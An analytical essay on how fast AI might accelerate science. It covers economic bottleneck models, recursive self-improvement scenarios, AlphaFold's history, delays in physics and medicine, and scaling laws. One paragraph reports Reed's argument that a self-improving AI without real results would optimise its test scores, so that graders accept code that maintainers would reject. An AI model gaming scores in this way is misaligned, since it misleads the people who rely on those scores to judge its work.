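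Simulation is the main way to do this. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, DeBardeleben (2026) observes that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone tests them. Thinking can also make experiments more informative by helping to choose the ones whose results would settle the most. If AI made every experiment as informative as five of today's, unlimited thinking would raise output to 10 even with σ at one half. That would match Amodei's tenfold acceleration with no extra experiments, so his figure isn't absurd on its face. Whether AI can make experiments five times as informative is an empirical question, and the answer may differ greatly between fields such as protein structure and depression.

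DeBardeleben accepts the objection that AI will also make it easier to select ideas and check results, since both involve reasoning, but replies that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model". People also need measurements to know where they can trust a simulation. And reasoning without new data may eventually stop producing new ideas. He describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues, who let an AI system generate connected scientific concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the new concepts no longer moved further from the starting point, although the system kept finding links among them. The experiment tested only one system, and a stronger one might get further before this happened.

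This limit doesn't apply to problems that need only reasoning and computing. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, gives the example of software, which AI can design and test thousands of times without touching the physical world. Parts of mathematics are similar. The degree–diameter problem asks how large a network can be if each point has a limited number of links and a short path joins every pair. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, in 80 of the 126 cases that a public table tracks. The table's history is incomplete, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the burst, but the formulas predict such a burst when *f* is close to 1.

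*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can remove the bottleneck of checking results. Automated laboratories will remove some of that bottleneck, but they will not make cells divide faster. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) notes that such laboratories arrange their experiments around the biological components without changing the components' own limits.

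### Weak links

Two recent economic models extend this from two inputs to a range of tasks. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) describes research as many complementary tasks, some done by people and some by machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The pace of progress depends on what share of the tasks machines do, how well they do them, and how strongly the tasks limit one another.

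In this model, making machines 1% better speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. If a laboratory spends a fifth of its budget on machines, making them 10% better speeds up progress by about 2%. Further improvements add less, because the machines' tasks take up a shrinking share of the budget. Benjamin Jones presents this as a way to quantify Amodei's idea of marginal returns to intelligence.

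Unlike the two-input formula, the model lets laboratories move money between tasks, which makes progress faster. Suppose that machines that were only just worth using become unlimited at half of all tasks, and that σ is one half. Progress becomes four times as fast, rather than twice as fast as in the simpler formula, because the laboratory now spends its whole budget on the other half. At 90% of tasks, progress becomes a hundred times as fast. These figures assume that prices stay constant. If every laboratory has more ideas than it can test, they will all bid for the same telescopes and patients, and their money will buy less.

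Charles Jones (a different Jones) and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of all spending, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). They suppose that tasks people could do at a computer make up a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, unlimited AI at all of these tasks would raise output by less than 20%. With σ at 0.5, the increase would be 50%.

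Their case for a low σ rests on estimates for labour and capital in general, and on the share of American business income that goes to computers. That share has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect if computers were poor substitutes for everything else. But AI that can propose experiments, which 1990s computers couldn't do, may substitute for other inputs in ways that older computers didn't.

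Jones and Tonetti then let automation produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. They also assume that ideas get harder to find. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model stops being useful at that point.

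Their slower scenario has three versions. In the first, machines eventually do every task. In the second, 3% of tasks always need people. In the third, the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The first version ends in explosive growth and the second in slow growth, but all three look the same for the next 75 years. A long record of steady progress is therefore poor evidence that no threshold lies ahead.

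The model's data on past automation are weak. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks firms had automated, a measurement they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation happened at half the speed ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points. They also warn that the draft's numbers may change.

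*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version of the weak-link model whose fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than Charles Jones allows. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues permits runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. All sides accept that weak links exist but disagree about how long the last ones will remain.

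The last few research tasks that AI takes over matter far more than the earlier ones. By Amdahl's formula, if AI does its share of a job 100 times faster, the whole job goes twice as fast when AI can do half of it, 9 times as fast at 90%, 50 times at 99% and 100 times at 100%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) cautiously concludes that growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late. They could still come suddenly, because an AI that took over research tasks at a steady rate would produce modest gains for years and most of its benefit at the end.

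### Long chains of steps

Even without a bottleneck, steady improvement can look like a jump when a result needs many correct steps in a row. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and a single mistake ruins the result, *n* steps succeed with probability *p*^*n*.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
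| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Suppose an AI gets each step of a derivation right 90% of the time, and its error rate per step halves every year. Its success rate on 50-step derivations rises from 0.5% to 8%, then 28%, then 53%. As with the chess programs, a physicist who tried it only in the first and fourth years would think it had acquired a new ability.

At that rate of improvement, a chain ten times as long crosses the halfway mark about 3.3 years later. The delay could be shorter in practice. Oettl cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of software tasks AI can manage doubles about every four months, which would make it ten times as long in just over a year. Either way, results that need chains of different lengths arrive at different times. A field whose open problems vary widely in length would see a steady stream of solutions, each of which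 looked sudden to the people working on it. For the whole field to be solved at once, most of its important problems would have to be about equally long.

The formula unrealistically assumes that nobody catches mistakes. Suppose the AI is still 90% reliable at each step, but a checker catches nine in ten of its errors and makes it redo those steps. Its chance of completing 50 steps correctly rises from 0.5% to 58%. A checker that catches every error, as software such as Lean does for the logic of a formal proof, would raise that to 100%, and the AI would need an average of about 56 attempts to complete the 50 steps. So a field can cross a threshold because somebody builds a good checker, even if the AI's reasoning doesn't improve.

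Checking is much less effective when the AI and its checker share the same misconception. DeBardeleben warns that agreement among several models proves little if they share training data and fail in the same ways. Repeating a step can also be slow. A program can retry a line of algebra in a second, but a biologist may need weeks to regrow a cell culture, and some errors in drug design show up only in a large trial.

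### AI that improves AI

A feedback loop could produce a sudden threshold. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. Whether this happens depends on how long each improvement takes compared with the one before.

Suppose AI's capability takes time *T* to double, and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a time of *T*/(1 − *r*). With *T* at 12 months and *r* at 0.7, that limit is 40 months, and ten doublings happen by month 39. With the same *T*, if *r* is 1, capability keeps doubling every year. If *r* is 1.2, because each advance is harder than the last, five doublings take more than seven years. A small change in *r* can therefore determine whether doublings get faster or slower. *r* is unlikely to stay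 constant, since making chips, adding electricity supply and running experiments on AI models all take time.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, assumes a strong feedback loop. According to a reader's reply beneath Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the scenario has AI research going 5 times faster once AI fully automates the coding, and about 25 times faster once AI matches the best researchers. The second figure comes from 200,000 copies working at 40 times human speed, equivalent to eight million researchers, so even this aggressive scenario assumes steeply diminishing returns from a larger workforce. The reader thinks a rapid explosion is likely, but would put the first figure at 3 instead of 5.

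Interconnects argues that such speeds are very unlikely, because AI research depends on messy work with data and on intuition about which large training runs to attempt, and because computing grows more expensive as models grow. It expected a lot of progress without obvious acceleration. Part of that case is now weaker, because it relied on AI having failed to make discoveries as of 2025. The argument about computing doesn't depend on that. It applies the complementary-inputs formula to computer experiments instead of laboratory ones.

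Some evidence now suggests that the loop has started. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every human workday, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record. He adds that extra computing may explain part of the rise in experiments, and that more activity is not the same as more progress. These figures show that *C* has grown, but not that each doubling is coming sooner than the last.

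Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even if AI self-improvement did run away, AI confined to a data centre would get better at AI research without getting much better at everything else. People and machines need practice to get good at most things, and most tasks lack the records to practise on. Code is an exception because programmers put the work itself on the internet, while people in most other jobs leave only commentary. Without real results to learn from, AI would optimise its test scores instead. Reed points out that on one popular programming test, software maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept.

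This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a few months of self-improvement would cure Alzheimer's. It is weaker against an AI with its own laboratory, which could collect the missing data. But that AI would learn only as fast as its experiments ran, so the feedback loop in AI research would make *C* enormous while *E* grew at its own pace. In the two-input formula with σ at one half, output would double and then rise only as *E* grew. A feedback loop could therefore push AI past a capability threshold for almost all reasoning while medical discovery merely improved.

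### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei expects something between those outcomes. His argument begins with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots: once it runs out of planes, more pilots add little. He suggests that people should ask the same about intelligence, and find out how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else is in short supply. He lists five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another.
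- Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only ten days.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the rules of clinical trials.
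- Physical laws set limits of their own, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Most of these limits loosen with time, because AI can design a test in cells that replaces one in animals, a better instrument, or a better trial. So Amodei pictures AI running into the limits at first, then increasingly finding ways around them. In the earlier formulas, he thinks AI will raise *E* and σ as well as *C*.

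He chooses a tenfold speed-up for biology after weighing the returns to intelligence against the delays in experimental work. The returns look high because a few researchers make a large share of the key discoveries, often repeatedly, and because many discoveries could have come earlier. Scientists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. But running experiments and building new equipment take some minimum time, and researchers must repeat these steps some minimum number of times. He thinks a hundredfold speed-up would need too many things to work the first time.

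The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks, because some of the 25 years were spent waiting for data. Biologists worked out in 2005 that the bacterial sequences match pieces of viruses, using databases of virus genomes that did not exist in the 1980s. But waiting for data probably doesn't explain the whole delay.

Amodei also expects AI to build better AI, but thinks this will affect science less than people imagine, because limits other than intelligence will still apply. In comments on his essay on the forum LessWrong, several readers object that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people for five to ten years, and that he gives no reason why progress should stop there. One doubts that anyone can be confident that a limit is unavoidable when AI could think about it more than civilisation has ever thought about any topic. Another expects human-like robots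 to speed up experiments at least tenfold, and molecular machinery to speed them up even more.

These are good reasons not to treat today's bottlenecks as permanent, but weaker reasons to expect a breakthrough by a particular date. Even if nobody can rule out a way around a limit, there may not be one, or nobody may be able to build it by 2036. Robots need factories, and molecular machinery would have to be developed through experiments that run at today's speed. The critics' strongest argument is that if AI speeds up experimental tools first, everything after that will go faster. Progress would then be slow before rising sharply, and the slow period could last anywhere from a year to several decades.

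### Whether a science can ever be complete

Amodei treats unpredictable systems as one of five obstacles, but Wolfram (2024), in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues that they will prevent AI from ever finishing science. Wolfram, a physicist who develops mathematical software, regards every natural process as a computation. He argues that some of these computations have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what a system will do after a million steps is to work through all of them. He calls this computational irreducibility, and it would apply even to an AI that knew the underlying laws perfectly.

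Wolfram illustrates this with cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour according to a simple rule. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable values on 32 million examples, then asked it to continue patterns it hadn't seen. It did well where the pattern was simple but got the details wrong where it was complicated. This is evidence about one small network. An AI that ran the rule as a program would get every cell right, but Wolfram's point is that it would have to do all the steps.

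The broader claim rests on what Wolfram calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, that no mind or machine can compute in a fundamentally more sophisticated way than such systems already do. The principle is an unproven hypothesis, although mathematicians have proved that no general method can predict the long-run behaviour of some simple programs. If Wolfram is right, no science that studies such systems has a completion threshold in the strict sense, because there will always be further questions that can be answered only by carrying out the computation.

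Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but it doesn't limit how fast each step can run. A fast enough computer could run an irreducible process in less time than nature takes, if people knew the rules and the starting conditions. Some questions about an irreducible system can also be answered without running every step. Wolfram holds that such systems always contain "pockets" of regularity, and that science is done in these pockets. One of his readers gives the example of a gas, whose future pressure, volume and temperature can be predicted from their current values even though nobody can follow each molecule.

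Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude* suggests that nature contains stable patterns too complicated for people to grasp, and that AI could discover and use them even if it couldn't explain them. It acknowledges that AI, like people, will struggle where data are sparse.

For medicine, Wolfram's argument is mainly relevant to how far simulation can replace trials. Computers could predict much of a patient's response to a drug if it depends on a manageable number of quantities, as the behavior of a gas does, but doctors will have to test the drug in people if the response depends on fine detail throughout the body. Which is true may vary by disease. Doctors can still control a disease without a complete theory of it. Edward Jenner introduced vaccination against smallpox in 1796, decades before the germ theory of disease, and vaccination eventually eradicated the virus, although nobody can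 yet simulate a whole immune system.

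## What earlier breakthroughs show about speed and delay

The models allow both sudden and gradual progress, and nobody has a good count of which has been more common for scientific problems. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for jumps and found ten that were each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor found in 1987. Because it was looking for jumps, these ten don't show how common jumps are, and most were engineering achievements. Protein structure prediction is the best single case of AI suddenly solving a scientific problem.

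### How AlphaFold solved protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard kinds, that folds into a particular shape. The shape helps determine what the protein does and which drugs will bind to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding a shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. A computer can't find the shape by trying every possibility, because a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. At 10^13 shapes a second, the search would take 10^34 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

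Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested prediction methods every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have found, or are about to find, but have not published. Teams predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare them with the measured ones without knowing which team made which prediction. The founders wanted a blind test because they suspected that some earlier successes were for proteins whose shapes the predictors already knew. The main score runs from 0 to 100:

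score = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids placed within 1 ångström of their measured position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that a score of 20 is close to random, a score of 50 means the overall fold is right, and scores above 80 mean the details are increasingly right too. Assessors have long treated a score of 90 as being as accurate as an experiment, though Lupas and colleagues put the threshold at 95.

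Progress in protein structure prediction largely stopped between 2002 and 2016. In 2018 the best scores on hard proteins rose from about 40 to over 60. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's first entry, won that year's competition, but other leading teams used similar neural networks, and AlphaFold had the best model for only about a third of the proteins. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold2, reached a median score of 92.4 over all proteins. On the hardest ones it usually scored above 80, while the next best team stayed below 60. Hill and Stein give 40, 60 and 90 as averages over all proteins, but the first two figures are for hard proteins only, so the comparison makes the second jump look bigger than it was. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold2, against 2.8 for the next best method.

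The assessor Nick Grishin concluded that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas's group could check this with a membrane protein whose shape it had tried and failed for almost a decade to work out from its own X-ray data. With AlphaFold2's prediction as a starting point, the group solved the structure readily.

Some of the build-up before 2018 did not show in the flat scores. Biologists had long suspected that if two positions in a protein tend to mutate together across species, they probably touch. Statistical methods became good at detecting this from about 2010, and deep learning improved them further in 2017. AlphaFold2 uses the same clue, lining up related sequences from many organisms to estimate which amino acids lie close together. It also takes account of geometry, since in any triangle of three amino acids no side can be longer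 than the other two combined. From this it builds a three-dimensional model, which it feeds back through the network several times to refine it. Its designers trained all these steps together to get the final shape right, whereas the 2018 version predicted distances first and built the shape separately.

Kohli (2026), who leads Google DeepMind's science work, names three features that made predicting protein structures suitable for AI in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*: an enormous number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data. The data took by far the longest. By 2021, after half a century of work, experimenters had deposited the structures of about 100,000 different proteins in a public database. At $100,000 each, those measurements would cost $10 billion. AlphaFold crossed a capability threshold within about two years, but only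 because thousands of laboratories had made gradual progress first. Few other fields have a comparable collection. Even today's general-purpose AI systems need this data. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, finds that coding agents predict structures reasonably well with access to the databases and much worse without them.

### What remained unsolved

In 2020 John Moult, who founded the contest, called the problem solved "in some sense". He meant predicting the shape of a single protein chain, and that judgement has held up. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models got every fold right in the 2024 round, and describes the gains since 2022 as subtle. But most proteins work in groups, whose structures are harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading teams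 predicted only slightly more than half of the groups to high accuracy.

CASP (2026) sees signs of a plateau and lists the areas where deep learning still falls short, including antibodies attached to their targets, drug-like molecules attached to proteins, RNA, and proteins that change shape. Several of these matter more to drug designers than the shape of a single protein chain. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a Chinese team came first in several categories in the 2026 round, including antibodies and other immune proteins, but ranking first doesn't show that the predictions are now accurate enough to use. The scores will also be hard to compare with earlier ones because CASP now asks experimenters for proteins that AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, predicts poorly.

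### Five years of consequences

Google DeepMind released 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. Lupas had predicted that AlphaFold2 would "change medicine". Biologists quickly began to use AlphaFold. For example, the biochemist Andrea Pauli knew that a protein on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of a sperm protein whose role in reproduction nobody had known. Pauli's team then guessed that this protein joins two others to form a complex that binds the egg protein, and confirmed this with experiments.

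To measure AlphaFold's wider effect, Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021 with proteins that did not, about which AlphaFold gave biologists much more new information. Basic research on the second group rose by 16 to 25% relative to the first, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. The number of tests of possible drugs against those proteins did not measurably rise, though this result is noisy and the data miss much of what companies do in private. It makes sense that drug makers would wait, because a company needs to know that a protein causes a disease before it pays to block it, and the protein's shape alone doesn't show that.

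Experimenters have deposited about as many protein structures a year since AlphaFold as they did before it. For proteins without a close relative of known structure, they now use an AlphaFold prediction as a starting point more than half the time.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's *AI in Science* (2025) finds that researchers who build on AlphaFold2 submit 45 to 49% more experimental structures. This is hard to reconcile with a flat total, unless productive researchers were more likely to adopt the tool or other researchers submitted fewer structures. The study matched researchers on their earlier careers, which makes the first explanation less likely but can't rule it out. Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science* discloses that Google DeepMind supported the work, although Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the analysis. Even this more favourable study finds only 2.5% more publications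 per researcher.

It is too early to judge AlphaFold's effect on approved drugs. Hill and Stein give the example of HIV protease, an enzyme that the virus needs to reproduce. Biologists published its structure in 1989, and regulators approved the first drug against it in 1995, after speeding up their procedures because of the AIDS epidemic. A six-year wait after AlphaFold's release would end in mid-2027, and the more usual wait of 10 to 15 years would end between 2031 and 2036.

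### From prediction to confirmation in physics

| Prediction | Confirmed | Delay | What physicists needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity bends starlight by a set amount (1915) | 1919 | 4 years | Existing telescopes and a solar eclipse |
| The Higgs boson, a particle linked to the origin of mass (1964) | 2012 | 48 years | A particle accelerator 27 kilometres around |
| Gravitational waves (1916) | 2015 | 99 years | Detectors that sense length changes far smaller than a proton |

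The delay in testing a theory depended on whether the instrument already existed. One test of general relativity could be done immediately because astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts by an extra 43 arcseconds a century. Einstein's theory gave that number without any adjustment. Science 2.0 calls this a postdiction, which is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. An AI that proposed a theory today could likewise check it at once against existing measurements.

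The 99 years between the prediction and detection of gravitational waves are a little misleading. Theorists argued until the late 1950s about whether the waves carried energy, and Einstein briefly concluded that they did not exist. An AI that reasoned better might have saved much of those 40 years. It could not have saved the rest as easily, because the detectors needed lasers, which engineers first built in 1960. The American detectors then ran from 2002 to 2010 without finding anything, and needed an upgrade to become sensitive enough. Astronomers got indirect evidence much earlier, from a pair of dead stars discovered in 1974 whose orbit shrinks as the theory predicts.

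Theory didn't predict the Higgs boson's mass, so nobody knew how powerful an accelerator would have to be to find it. CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and physicists used it to find the particle 18 years later. On the same schedule, a similar machine approved today would produce its result in 2044. It's therefore unlikely that anyone will complete the laws of physics by the early 2030s, unless the deciding evidence comes from instruments that already exist or are nearly finished.

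Dubach's *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* cites the Higgs boson and gravitational waves as evidence that fundamental physics has slowed since the early 1970s and has mostly confirmed old predictions. It also gives a much faster example, nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938. The United States dropped an atomic bomb less than seven years later. Its government had put more than 100,000 people to work on the bomb during a war. So large machines don't have to take decades, but building them quickly takes money and labour on a scale that fundamental physics has never received.

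### Superconductors: data without an explanation

Sometimes scientists have the data but still lack an explanation. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM found the first of the cuprates, the copper-based superconductors. It worked at about 35 degrees above absolute zero, a record. Within a year other researchers found a related material that worked at 93 degrees, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. This is the 1987 jump on AI Impacts' list.

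Forty years later, physicists still have no agreed theory of the cuprates, which is why Discovered Materials is offering its prize. They agree that the electrons move in pairs, as in ordinary superconductors, and they agree on the symmetry of the pairs, but not on what holds the pairs together. Many suspect magnetism. Computer studies of a simplified model of the electrons have produced superconductivity, but it isn't clear how much of the real materials' behaviour the model captures.

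Forty years without an explanation isn't unusual. Physicists discovered ordinary superconductivity in 1911 and explained it in 1957, and for part of that time they lacked quantum mechanics, which the explanation depends on. With cuprates, they have known the basic equations all along and have published tens of thousands of papers of measurements. If AI can settle old questions just by reasoning about existing data, cuprates should be one of the first places in the physical sciences where we see it happen.

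### Hepatitis C, cancer and the genome

The cure for hepatitis C, a common and deadly disease, is close to the best result medicine can offer. Scientists identified the virus in 1989, and in December 2013 American regulators approved sofosbuvir, the drug at the centre of the first treatments to cure more than 90% of patients with tablets alone. For the first ten of those 24 years, researchers had no good way to make the virus copy itself in laboratory cells, so they couldn't easily test drugs against it. Human trials of sofosbuvir took only about four years, because the drug worked so well and doctors could see within months whether the virus had gone. This supports Amodei's argument that trials of very effective drugs can be short, but most of the delay in this case came earlier, in the laboratory.

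The World Health Organization estimated that 50 million people still had chronic hepatitis C in 2022, nine years after the cure became available, and that about a million more caught it each year. It also estimated that only a fifth of those infected had received treatment. Most of the rest didn't know they had it. A course of sofosbuvir initially cost $84,000 in the United States. Better AI would do little to change this unless it made testing and treatment cheaper.

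Cancer is many diseases, and their combined death rate has fallen slowly. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, the start of the American "war on cancer", in December 1971, and some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. In 1971 cancer killed about 199 in every 100,000 Americans, after adjusting for age. The rate rose to 215 in 1991 and then fell by about a third, to roughly 142 in 2023. That is less than 30% below the 1971 rate, and much of the fall came from people giving up smoking.

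Outcomes for some individual cancers improved much faster. In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormal chromosome in patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia. In 2001 regulators approved imatinib, which blocks the protein that this abnormality produces, and a disease that had usually killed within several years became one that most patients live with. The change was sudden for those patients, but it came 41 years after the chromosome was noticed and barely shows in the overall cancer death rate. If AI found many such drugs at once, that rate would fall faster. Amodei's forecast for 2036 would require such drugs for hundreds of types of cancer, most of which have no single fault to block.

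The promises for the human genome sound much like today's promises for AI. When scientists announced a first draft in June 2000, President Clinton said that our children's children might "know the term cancer only as a constellation of stars". Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected genetic diagnosis of diseases within ten years and new treatments starting perhaps five years later. Clinton's forecast could still come true, because it was about his generation's grandchildren. Collins was partly right, since doctors now diagnose many rare diseases and choose many cancer drugs by reading genes.

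But the transformation was much smaller than the fall in the cost of sequencing, from about $100 million per genome in 2001 to a few hundred dollars now. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of these. Much research still concentrates on proteins that scientists knew about before they had the genome. So a resource can become a hundred thousand times cheaper without speeding up medicine as much, because other steps then limit progress.

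### More researchers for the same progress

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this slowdown in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its number of researchers. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

- The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers by the end. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or nearly 7% a year.
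- For corn, yields kept rising while research productivity fell by 6 to 10% a year, depending on which research they counted. It fell more slowly for soybeans, wheat and cotton.
- In medicine, the number of new drugs approved per researcher fell by about 3.5% a year from 1970 to 2015, which halves it every 20 years.

Critics object to measuring progress in percentages. Going from one million to two million transistors counts the same as going from one billion to two billion, although the second step adds a thousand times as many. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity across the economy grows by roughly constant amounts, so a falling percentage doesn't have to mean that ideas are harder to find. The objection matters a lot for chips but doesn't apply to the drug figures, which are simple counts.

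A count of drugs treats a cure for hepatitis C as equal to a slightly better blood-pressure tablet, and it depends on how strict regulators are. Researchers may also have become less productive on average because a growing profession takes in less talented people, or because more of them duplicate each other's work. Even if every existing field gets harder, scientists can open new ones. The paper does report a similar decline for the American economy as a whole, which includes new fields, but that result again depends on measuring growth in percentages.

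The chip figures imply that each doubling needs about 14% more researchers than the one before, which allows a rough estimate of what AI might do. If AI made the research workforce ten times larger overnight and it then stayed that size, the next 17 doublings would take about 13 years, instead of 34 at the old pace. By then the field would be ten times harder and progress would be back to its old speed. This would look like a sharp threshold followed by a long slowdown. To keep the faster pace, the AI workforce would have to keep growing, which is possible if computing keeps getting cheaper. The estimate assumes that ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, so it overstates the speedup in fields where progress has to wait for experiments.

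### Hand-picked cases and scarce researchers

People choose historical cases because of how they ended. AlphaFold is famous because it succeeded suddenly, and gravitational waves are famous partly because they took so long to detect. A fairer test would start with a list written in advance. In the early 1970s the Soviet physicist Vitaly Ginzburg listed the physics problems he considered most important, including high-temperature superconductivity, gravitational waves and controlled nuclear fusion. Physicists discovered high-temperature superconductivity about 15 years later and detected gravitational waves after about 44 years, and they are still working on a fusion power station. None of the three was achieved within a decade, though they are only part of one person's list.

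Expert researchers were also scarce in all these cases. A problem that went unsolved for 20 years may have needed a 20-year experiment, or a six-month experiment that nobody had time to try, and the dates alone don't show which. Researchers spent ten years looking for a way to make the hepatitis C virus multiply in cells, much of it on trial and error in a small number of laboratories. Thousands of AI systems suggesting what to try next, with robots to try it, might have found a way in one or two years. Past delays are therefore weak evidence about how fast AI could complete steps that depend on ideas or available researchers, and stronger evidence about steps such as building a collider or following patients for years.

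## How far results follow spending on compute

Many past delays in science came from a shortage of skilled researchers, and computing power can now replace some of them. So a simple way to forecast AI's contribution to science is to estimate how much computing people will buy and assume that discoveries will follow. On that assumption, progress would be gradual and roughly predictable from the computing budget.

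Results only partly follow spending on compute. More compute does improve models smoothly, but better methods seem to have contributed more than extra chips in recent years. A small, smooth improvement in a model has also sometimes led to many problems being solved within months.

### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

Developers build a language model by training it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. They then measure its error on text it hasn't seen. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of the training compute *C*:

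loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by about 11%, provided that the model and its training data grow too. The loss fell without jumps as compute grew by many powers of ten.

Results on hard problems follow a similar pattern as inference compute increases. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart of the model's scores on a mathematics contest for American school students. About 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, and the points lay close to a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The odds of success rose 16-fold, from 1:4 to 4:1, or by a factor of four for each tenfold increase in compute. If a harder problem followed the same rule, a model with a 1% chance of solving it would have a 4% chance with ten times the compute, 14% with a hundred times and 39% with a thousand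 times. On some tests, however, scores level off early.

Since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, researchers have disputed whether abilities also appear suddenly. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 almost always failed at three-digit addition, but accuracy rose sharply once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations.

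Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. A test that demands an exact answer gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

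Their criticism was right about the models, but it is less reassuring for forecasting science. One false step invalidates a proof, so a score that gives no partial credit is often the one that matters.

Later work again found a kind of threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, models of different sizes all performed at chance until their loss fell below about the same level, even when the scoring gave credit for gradual improvement.

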